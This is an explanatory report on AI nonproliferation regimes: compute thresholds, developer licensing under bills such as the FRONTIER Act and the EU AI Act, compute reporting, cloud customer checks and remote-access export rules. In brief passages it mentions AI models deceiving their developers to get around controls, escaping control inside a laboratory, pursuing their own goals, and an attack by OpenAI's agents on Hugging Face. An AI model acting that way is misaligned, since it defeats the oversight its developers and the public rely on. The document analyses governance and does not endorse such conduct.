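# AI nonproliferation regimes, from developer licensing to the monitoring of individuals

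## What would an AI nonproliferation regime prevent, and what makes one more invasive than another?

An AI nonproliferation regime is a set of rules, checks and penalties meant to stop people from building or spreading dangerous AI systems. The name comes from nuclear arms control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear sites. AI has no comparable regime, though parts of one exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys these parts, which include the restrictions the United States began placing on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and the extra duties the European Union's AI Act puts on developers of very large models. Researchers have proposed much more, and the most far-reaching plans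 would station inspectors in datacenters and have officials interview AI scientists about their work.

### How developers make a model, and what it takes to run one

A modern AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In the long first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer starts with near-random weights and has the model predict what comes next in a piece of text. A computer measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After this is repeated over trillions of word fragments, the model can write, program and solve problems. A shorter stage, post-training, then shapes the model's behaviour and adds skills. Anyone who has the weights can do more post-training later.

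Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The total for a model is its training compute. Specialised chips do the arithmetic, and the Nvidia H100 has become the yardstick for them, so that people speak of a datacenter's size in "H100-equivalents". *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) gives the relation between these quantities:

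chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (training time in seconds × peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of that peak achieved in practice)

An H100 running at half its peak of about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations per second performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which the EU's extra duties begin, requires about 1,300 such chips running for 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires nearly 13,000 for the same period.

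Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computing power than training it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of the two models took 2.1 million H100-hours, which is 240 years on one chip or 88 days on a thousand. The finished weights fill about 61 gigabytes, and the model runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16. Training takes more because the chips have to work through the whole mass of text, correcting the weights again and again and exchanging those corrections over very fast connections. Answering a question only requires passing it through weights that no longer change.

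This contrast has a limit, because a few chips can run only a few copies of a model. A company that serves millions of users also fills datacenters with inference. Extra computing at the time of use can also replace some of the computing a developer would have spent on training. For instance, a user can run many copies of a model in parallel and keep the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this substitution as a separate loophole in any rule that counts only training compute. So a small group with a stolen model could run it, but could not do everything with it that its maker could.

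Regulators focus on chips because they are easier to control than data and algorithms, which people can copy at no cost. A chip sits in one place, and its owner has to buy it and power it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which set out much of the case for governing AI through computing, described AI supercomputers with tens of thousands of linked chips and power needs of up to dozens of megawatts. Such a site is hard to hide. The paper also noted that a handful of firms control the supply chain and that officials can measure computing in FLOP. One difficulty is that the same chips can train models and run them. Some manufacturers make chips specialised for inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that owners could probably use some of these for training without much effort.

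### What a regime has to stop

From here on, a "dangerous model" means one that could cause catastrophic harm, or that someone could modify or use to build a model that could. The harms most often discussed are biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that pursue their own goals and escape human control. Nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do, so a law cannot simply ban dangerous models. Most proposals instead use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

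The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require prior approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. These strict limits reflect the concerns of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft. They think that superintelligence, an AI far beyond humans at every mental task, could plausibly cause human extinction. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but the draft is a useful example because it specifies who would check what, how often, and with what consequences.

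A regime can try to stop the training of a dangerous model, the spread of its weights, or its use. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, similarly distinguish restrictions on training, post-training and inference, and they point out that the right target depends on how far AI development has progressed. While no dangerous model exists, authorities can concentrate on the few organisations with enough chips to train one. Once such a model exists, limits on new training do not contain it, so someone has to guard its weights and monitor how people use them.

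Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI acknowledges that after such a release it can no longer revoke access, and that determined attackers can retrain the model to ignore its safety rules. An open-weight model is not necessarily dangerous. OpenAI deliberately retrained its larger gpt-oss model for biological and cyber tasks before release, and its safety advisers concluded that the result stayed below the company's "High" capability level. But if a developer misjudges a model's danger, it cannot undo the release.

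How invasive a regime must be depends as much on who might break its rules as on what it forbids. Known companies have offices, lawyers and bank accounts, and most want to stay in business, so the threat of fines influences them. A state writes its own laws and can hide a project inside a military base, so only other states can check on it. Small groups may lack the money to train a large model but could steal or download one, or rent chips under a false name. Individuals become a concern only if ordinary computers become powerful enough to do serious harm, and the argument for monitoring everyone rests on that possibility.

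### The five levels

Barnett and colleagues catalogue 35 technical measures, from tracking chip shipments to following the movements of key researchers. The measures in this and other proposals fall into five levels, based on what the authority has to look at. The table describes a typical form of each level. The 90-day interval is from the draft treaty.

| Level | Whom the authority watches | What it sees | How often | What it can order |
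|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer licensing | Companies that develop the largest models | Training plans and safety tests, sometimes code and data | Before each covered training run or release | Refuse or withdraw permission, pause a run |
| 2. Compute reporting | Developers, and cloud companies that rent out chips | How much compute went to which model or customer | At set dates, or when use passes a threshold | Disclosure, corrections, fines |
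| 3. Chip tracking | Makers, sellers and owners of AI chips | Type, number, serial numbers and location of chips | At each sale or move, with a full register every 90 days | Block a transfer, move chips to a declared site |
| 4. Datacenter inspection | Datacenter operators, and indirectly their customers | Power use, network traffic, the kind of work the chips do | Anything from periodic visits to constant presence | Switch chips off |
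| 5. Monitoring of people | AI researchers; in the widest versions, anyone with a capable computer | Employment, research, use of computers | Anything from single interviews to constant surveillance | Stop a line of research, prosecute |

A licence is a permission that the state can refuse or revoke. Registration is milder, since the developer has to tell the state what it is doing but need not wait for approval. Chip tracking shows officials where a chip is but not what it computes, so some proposals add inspection. Monitoring people addresses the risks that remain when hardware is monitored, especially new ideas that would let someone train a dangerous model with fewer chips.

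A government can also have the power to observe what people do without the power to give them orders, or the reverse. Ansari distinguishes three functions: monitoring shows how people are using compute, verification tests whether claims about that use are true, and enforcement constrains or punishes. A reporting requirement is only monitoring unless someone checks the reports and can act on them.

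### Four measures of invasiveness

How invasive a regime is depends on how many people it covers, how private the information it collects is, how often it checks, and how much force backs its rules. These do not always increase together, so the levels run only roughly from mild to harsh.

The number of people covered can vary enormously within one level. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. "Monitoring AI researchers" could mean monitoring any of these groups. The definition of the hardware matters just as much. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes computing controls as a blunt instrument and calls for chip specifications that would exclude the vast majority of computers.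 The draft treaty tries to do this by exempting any set of chips with less capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025 and which very few individuals could match with their own hardware.

A regime is more invasive when it lets officials see more private information. A chip's serial number reveals little about anyone, but training data can contain medical records, banking data and trade secrets. The draft treaty would let officials review all of this data, under supervision, before they approve a training run. On this measure, a strict licence review can be more invasive than a chip register, although licensing is the lowest level. Engineering could make checks less invasive. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a datacenter, checked by both sides, in which a computer tests whether an activity obeys the rules without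 revealing its content. They think such a system could be ready within a few years, given serious effort. It would let inspectors check computations closely while exposing less secret information, which matters greatly to states that fear revealing secrets to a rival when they prove their compliance.

The frequency of checks ranges from a single declaration to an inspector permanently on site. The draft treaty combines registers every 90 days, at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, and continuous checks at declared datacenters. Constant official presence is already normal in some workplaces. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector on site. Private homes have no resident inspectors, which is why frequency matters much more once a regime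 covers private individuals.

A regime uses force against those who refuse to comply. It may fine them, revoke their licence, cut the power to their datacenter or imprison them. Between states, the force can be much more severe. Scher and colleagues would start with sanctions but permit sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against a project aimed at superintelligence, whether the project broke the limits on training or failed to declare its chips. A chip register seems harmless compared with a camera in a server hall, but states could use military strikes to enforce either one.

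One monitoring measure can be more invasive than another because it watches people more often or because it covers more people. Suppose a government installs cameras that run day and night in ten large datacenters with 300 employees each. The cameras film about 3,000 workers, in buildings where they already expect tight security. Suppose the government instead requires everyone who owns a gaming chip, the graphics processor in a home gaming computer, to register their name and address once. The register would cover millions of homes and give the state a list of private citizens who have done nothing except buy a computer. Technical analysis can't settle which measure is worse overall, and ranking them on a single scale would hide the disagreement between frequency and coverage.

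The number of people a regime monitors depends partly on how private the information it collects is. Cameras pointed at racks of chips record little besides the staff. If inspectors may also read the data the chips are processing, the regime can monitor everyone whose questions and documents pass through the building, which for a popular AI service means a large part of the public. Limiting what inspectors may read can therefore protect more people than limiting where they may go.

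### How the levels lean on one another

A government can combine levels. The draft treaty uses all five: approval before training, reports of planned runs, a chip register, inspectors and cameras in datacenters, and interviews with researchers. Higher levels often depend on the records that lower ones produce. Barnett and colleagues observe that authorities have to know where the hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. According to Scher and colleagues, this is still necessary when chips have built-in technical controls, because an owner whose chips nobody can find could decline to install the software that activates the controls.

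The lower levels also depend on the higher ones for accuracy. Ansari finds that the rules adopted so far rely on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Chip makers' sales records would expose some omissions, and datacenter inspections would expose others. Monitoring people does not require a chip register, but it can help complete one. Scher and colleagues suggest that investigators looking for undeclared chips interview the technicians who know how to build datacenters.

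## What can licensing and registering developers achieve?

The lowest level of a nonproliferation regime deals with the companies that train the largest models, which lawmakers call frontier models. These companies are few and easy to find. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, estimates that there are five to ten in the United States. A government can ask them for information, have outsiders check it, or forbid them to proceed without permission. People often call all three measures "licensing", although only the permission requirement is a form of licensing.

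### Registration, disclosure, audit and licence

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill contains all of these duties except developer licensing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains how each would work.

Larger developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a public list of them. The summary includes no power for this official to refuse a registration.

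The bill's disclosure rules would require more information about a company's work. Larger developers would publish a safety plan, which the bill calls a frontier AI framework. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks, and would report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary, such as the theft of model weights or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

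The bill provides for two kinds of outside audit. Once a year, an independent auditor would check whether a larger developer had followed its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan that just met the legal minimum could pass this check by following it. The very largest developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", which could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the plan was good enough.

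A company that needs a licence cannot release its model until officials grant one, so the model remains unreleased if they never answer. Under the other duties, a company may release its model without waiting for approval once it has registered, published its reports and passed its audit.

Several recent bills also let officials stop a model after finding it dangerous. This power resembles the withdrawal of a licence, except that the government has to show that the model is dangerous, whereas an applicant for a licence has to show that it is safe enough.

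### Where the licensing proposal came from

The standard version of the proposal appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper started from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after release, and models can spread widely. It recommended creating a process for setting safety standards, requiring developers to register and report so that officials could see what they were doing, and making developers comply with the standards. Licensing was one way to secure compliance, and a milder one was to give a supervisory authority the power to enforce the standards. The standards would include risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny and continued monitoring afterwards.

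The Institute for Law & AI's memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that an American president could not set up the broadest version of such a regime, in which the government licenses AI hardware, the creation of frontier models and their release, without Congress. At the time, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial supply, but only to require developers to report on their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The memo did find a possible route to a partial licence in the same Act, which lets the president allocate scarce materials. In theory, the government could reserve AI chips for companies that met its conditions. But no president had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and the memo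 considered this use unlikely.

American legislators have also mostly avoided requiring developers to get permission. California's SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid disasters, and the state could have sued those who failed to do so. The bill did not require a licence, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure.

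### How a licence would work

A licensing law must specify who needs a licence, what an applicant must show, who decides, and how the state can revoke it. The clearest recent example is the National AI Charter Act, a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes its terms, which follow the American system for licensing national banks.

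Under the framework, every AI company would need a federal charter. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trains its own model to detect fraud would need a charter.

The applicant would in effect need two licences, one to operate as an AI company and another to release each high-risk system. For the first, the company would need an independent chief safety officer and board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and an advocate for the public. Its executives would certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that the company was following the rules. It could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. For the second, high-risk systems would go to isolated government facilities, where the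 company would have to demonstrate their safety before the government approved their release.

The hard part of licensing is demonstrating that a model is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because its evaluations of severe risks and its third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. The same objection applies with more force to a licence, since an examiner without a reliable test can only approve everything or refuse everything. The FRONTIER Act gives its verification organisations a loose standard: a developer has reduced the risk enough when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the probability and the size of each. Someone would still have to estimate the chance that a model helps a terrorist kill thousands of people and weigh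 it against benefits such as faster drug discovery.

An examiner could check other things today, including how well the company guards its weights, whom it hires for sensitive work, and whether it can switch its systems off. A licence based on these checks would show that the company is competent, but not that its model is safe. It would still help somewhat with nonproliferation, because weak security is one way a dangerous model could reach people who would misuse it.

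Jayapal's charters would come up for renewal every ten years, which is a very long time in AI. Ten years before she released the framework, nobody had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A model could turn out to be dangerous between renewals, so the framework also requires companies to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal safety inspectors could trigger by direct order.

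The most detailed licence in the current bills applies to auditors. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an organisation that wants to verify frontier developers must submit a plan. It has to describe its tests and methods, how it would get a developer to correct a fault, how it would keep up with new technology, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary may license it only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. The bill also lists the findings that oblige the Under Secretary to revoke the licence:

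- The plan is misleading, or the organisation fails to follow it.
- The organisation loses its independence from the industry.
- Models that it verified turn out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It fails to meet its other obligations as a verifier.

A licence for developers could follow the same pattern. The obsolescence clause would be especially useful, since it lets the state withdraw permission when the technology has changed, even if nobody has broken a rule.

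### Should the model or the company trigger the rules?

Jayapal's framework covers every AI company, so it needs no threshold. Other laws and bills need a trigger, a fact about a model or company that makes the duties apply. The trigger is usually training compute. SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a poor choice, and their best evidence is OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024, the same month as Newsom's veto. Many people had expected OpenAI's next leading model to be much larger than GPT-4, but the company instead trained o1 to reason at length before answering. A small version released with it, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, yet almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 is further evidence, since it used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one twenty-fifth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.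 Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect companies to keep models just under the threshold, and cheaper computing to bring more and more ordinary models above it. SB 1047's drafters tried to prevent the second problem by covering only models whose compute also cost at least $100 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if dangerous abilities themselves triggered the law, developers would have a reason not to test for them, since they could avoid the law that way. The public currently depends on those tests for much of what it knows about the danger.

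Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. American law regulates banks this way because a bank's failure can make a safe product risky at any moment. It regulates medicines one product at a time because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. To Ball and Ramakrishnan, frontier AI looks more like banking. Some of its risks do not come from any single model. A spy may steal a valuable training method, an employee may sabotage safety systems, or hundreds of small models may together do what a large one can. A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already have ways of treating linked firms as one, and with so few firms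 at the frontier, this would be easy to spot.

The two triggers cover different companies. The draft treaty gives a price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, the nearly 13,000 chips needed to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days cost roughly $400 million, so a company could train a model above the compute threshold while spending far less than $1 billion. Another company could spend $2 billion on many small models without any of them reaching 10²⁶ FLOP.

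The FRONTIER Act combines a compute threshold with financial ones. A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It becomes a "large" one if, over 36 months, it also takes in more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. The "very large" tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. An earlier draft from June had a simpler test for large developers, annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

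The July version counts a developer as large only if both its revenue and its spending are high enough. A laboratory that lives on investors' money, sells nothing and keeps its models to itself would therefore not count as large, however much it spent. It would have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety plan or undergo an audit. Yet thieves can still steal a model that has never been on sale, and a model can escape control inside the laboratory. Anthropic's proposal would close this gap by requiring only one of the two. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million *or* whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion.

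A second weakness of the U.S. House of Representatives bill for nonproliferation is that the Under Secretary must review its thresholds at least every two years but may only raise them. If better methods allowed someone to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. The draft treaty sets its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times lower than the level at which the American duties begin.

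### What is law and what is only proposed

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or when the developer learns that it will. The developer must then also test the model, secure it and report serious incidents. Developers do not need approval before they release a model, but the Commission can later require them to restrict or withdraw it.

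In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and all frontier developers to report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November. Trahan's office lists Illinois' SB 315 with these two as a closely related frontier-safety statute. Utah nearly passed a similar bill, HB 286, which would have required safety plans and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill died in the state Senate after the White House told the Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed".

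| Duty or power | Where it appears, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Registration | Law: EU AI Act (notification), New York's RAISE Act. Proposed: FRONTIER Act |
| Disclosure | Law: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315. Proposed: FRONTIER Act; its November rewrite, with wider incident reporting; Anthropic's draft bill |
| Outside audit | Proposed: FRONTIER Act; its November rewrite, which adds audits where AI helps to build new AI; Anthropic's draft bill, with registered evaluators |
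| Stopping a model after a finding of danger | Law: EU AI Act. Proposed: FRONTIER Act, by order of the Secretary of Commerce; Senate draft, by government decision open to challenge in court; Anthropic's draft bill, by a federal judge only |
| Licence | Proposed: Jayapal's National AI Charter framework |

Only Jayapal's framework would create a true licence, and it is not yet a bill. Among the bills with a published text, the FRONTIER Act comes closest. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.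 If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. A developer that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

Anthropic's draft sets a similar threshold of harm but leaves the decision to a court. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. Baker Botts observes that no incident the leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused deaths or damage on that scale. Those incidents would include the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. But the test concerns future risk, so a judge could in principle act before anyone was hurt.

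The Senate draft is harder to classify. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) says the draft would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of certain models. That power would be a licence if companies had to submit each model and wait for an answer, or a veto if they could release a model unless the government objected. In mid-September there was no public text to show which it would be, and the negotiators still disagreed over who would run the safety tests.

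Some members of Congress want prohibitions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill against models that can improve themselves, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems, according to the same survey. If the future agency could lift the Sanders-Casar pause for some companies and not others, the pause would work as a licensing system.

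None of the federal proposals had become law by the start of December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. After Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January lapse and must be reintroduced.

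The rewrite matters most for the states. The July text would bar them from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary of 19 November instead makes the federal requirements a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text.

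### Is disclosure enough?

One argument for requiring only disclosure is that there is no agreement yet on which properties make a model dangerous or how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is to reduce this uncertainty. Rules that force companies to reveal what they find would give lawmakers evidence for stricter measures later. A licensing office would have to decide now which models to approve, using disputed tests, and each mistaken refusal would keep a useful product from the public. Disclosure also has political support. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both the large developers and the safety advocates already favoured disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

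Disclosure rules can also constrain what a company does. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must comply with the safety plan it publishes, so violating the plan is an offence. The fine is up to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. That maximum is about 11% of what the smallest company in the "very large" tier spends on AI each year, which is about $3.3 billion. A board would notice a fine that large, but a company racing to release a very profitable model might decide to pay it.

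One objection is that disclosure doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act requires the report on a new model "before or when deploying" it, so a company could publish a frank report on a dangerous model the same day it released the model to the public. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that when the June draft came out, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

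The Secretary's emergency orders partly address this objection, but they work badly when a release is irreversible. A verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who then has to prepare an order. OpenAI's larger open-weight model is 61 gigabytes, which takes less than an hour and a half to download on an ordinary 100-megabit connection. Thousands of people could have copies before the Secretary received the referral. The delay matters much less for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can still switch it off.

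It seems reasonable, then, to treat a release differently depending on whether the developer keeps control of the weights. If it does, disclosure backed by a stop order may be enough. If it plans to publish the weights of a model near a dangerous level of ability, the check has to come before release, and only a licence or something very like it guarantees that. The FRONTIER Act moves a little in this direction. It counts the release of a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification", which requires a new report, but it does not make the developer wait for anyone to read the report.

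### Whom these rules do not reach

Registration and licensing work on companies that have something to lose. The leading American developers do, and they are currently the ones with the computing power to train the largest models. The rules also require an office that can implement them. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for doing little to establish one.

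A law on developers gives no duties to people who have only downloaded a model's weights, because they have trained nothing. American export controls do not fill this gap because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, they generally exempt software that has been published without restrictions. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for that case. Strict rules on possessing and using powerful models might then become necessary, but they would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between states.

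Licensing and registration give a government some power over foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act covers any company that operates in "interstate or foreign commerce", which probably includes a Chinese company with American customers. The US government could fine that company or bar it from the American market, but it could not send an auditor to Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, or stop a training run there. The EU has the same difficulty with companies that do not sell in Europe.

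Governments also exempt themselves. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so an American military project could train the same model that the Secretary had forbidden a private company to build. Other states have no reason to accept such an exemption, which is partly why the draft treaty covers governments as well as companies.

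The public list would include only companies that registered themselves, so it would not help officials find a secret project. The penalties would apply only after someone noticed the project. To find it, officials would need information from someone other than the developer, and the most obvious sources are the cloud companies that rent out the chips.

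## What do compute reports and cloud customer checks reveal?

The developer of a large model can estimate the compute used to train it from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. The cloud company that rents the developer its chips can estimate the same figure from how many chips were used and for how long. The second level of a nonproliferation regime requires both companies to report the training compute.

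### Estimating training compute

For today's language models, engineers use a simple approximation:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights, and the tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The chip uses two operations to make a prediction, multiplying the weight by an incoming number and adding the result to a running total. It uses about four more to work out how to correct the weight.

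Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The example model's 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 10% below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ in President Biden's rescinded Executive Order 14110. The developer would reach the EU threshold by training on another 1.7 trillion tokens. Many models use only part of their weights for any one token, and only that part counts in the formula. If the example model used a tenth of its weights at a time, its training would take 9 × 10²³ FLOP. An official who knows only a model's advertised size can therefore overestimate its training compute by a factor of ten.

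A cloud company has to estimate a customer's compute from chip use. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is half an H100's peak, the example run takes 2.5 million H100-hours. The company knows the hours from its bills, but it may not know how efficiently the customer used them. If the chips ran at a quarter of their peak, the same hours would yield only 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What the two kinds of report contain

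Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. According to Ansari, companies also had to report any computing cluster they hosted that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The computing threshold equals the peak speed of about 50,000 H100s. A cluster just under it, running at half its peak, could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 23 days, so officials would have learned about only the very largest sites from these cluster reports.

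A developer can report what a run is for, how the weights are guarded and what the safety tests found, and no cloud company could supply all of this. But the reports omit every run below the threshold and any run the developer chooses to hide.

Cloud companies' records are less informative about what the computing is for, but they are harder for the developer to manipulate. According to Ansari, they already include the type of chip, the hours used, how the chips are connected, the power they draw and the network traffic. The companies collect this data for billing and fraud detection, so a government could ask for it now. But each company's records cover only its own business, and they leave out chips that a developer owns. Some of the largest developers run their own datacenters, so they have no cloud company to report on them.

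Chip-hours do not identify the person behind an account, so governments borrow a banking practice called "know your customer". The cloud company checks the customer's identity, who ultimately owns the business, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. Executive Order 14110 called for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Ansari takes the order as proof that cloud reporting is workable, but concedes that nobody tested the reporting's accuracy against people trying to cheat. The order is weak evidence because it lasted less than 15 months.

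Egan and Heim, as summarised by Ansari, propose that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 28 million H100-hours at the efficiency assumed above. A company could therefore start asking questions at 7 million, a quarter of that total, without reading the customer's code or data.

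Officials who receive both reports can compare them. Suppose the developer of the example model declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its cloud bill shows 6 million H100-hours instead of the expected 2.5 million. The developer may have hidden a second run, spent the extra hours on failed experiments, or used its chips at about 21% of their peak. The comparison would expose a large lie, but officials could mistake a moderate one for poor engineering. They would need checks inside the datacenter to tell the difference.

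### Renting restricted chips from abroad

The United States has applied customer checks most forcefully to foreign companies that rent chips they are barred from buying. Its export controls were written for goods that cross a border, but a Chinese company that rents an Nvidia chip in Malaysia receives only the results of a computation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand for advanced chips then rose in Southeast Asia, where new datacenters served customers in China.

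Congress began to close this gap in January 2026, when the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22, as CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) records. The bill would let Commerce control a foreign person's use of an American-controlled chip over a network when that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It sets no compute threshold and leaves the details to later regulations. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief, criticises the Senate's companion bill for defining cloud services too narrowly. Neither version had become law by early December.

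Commerce acted anyway, issuing an interim rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that took effect on 19 November 2026 and remains open for comment until 19 January. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign datacenter if the exporter knows that the site will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country on the US arms-embargo list.

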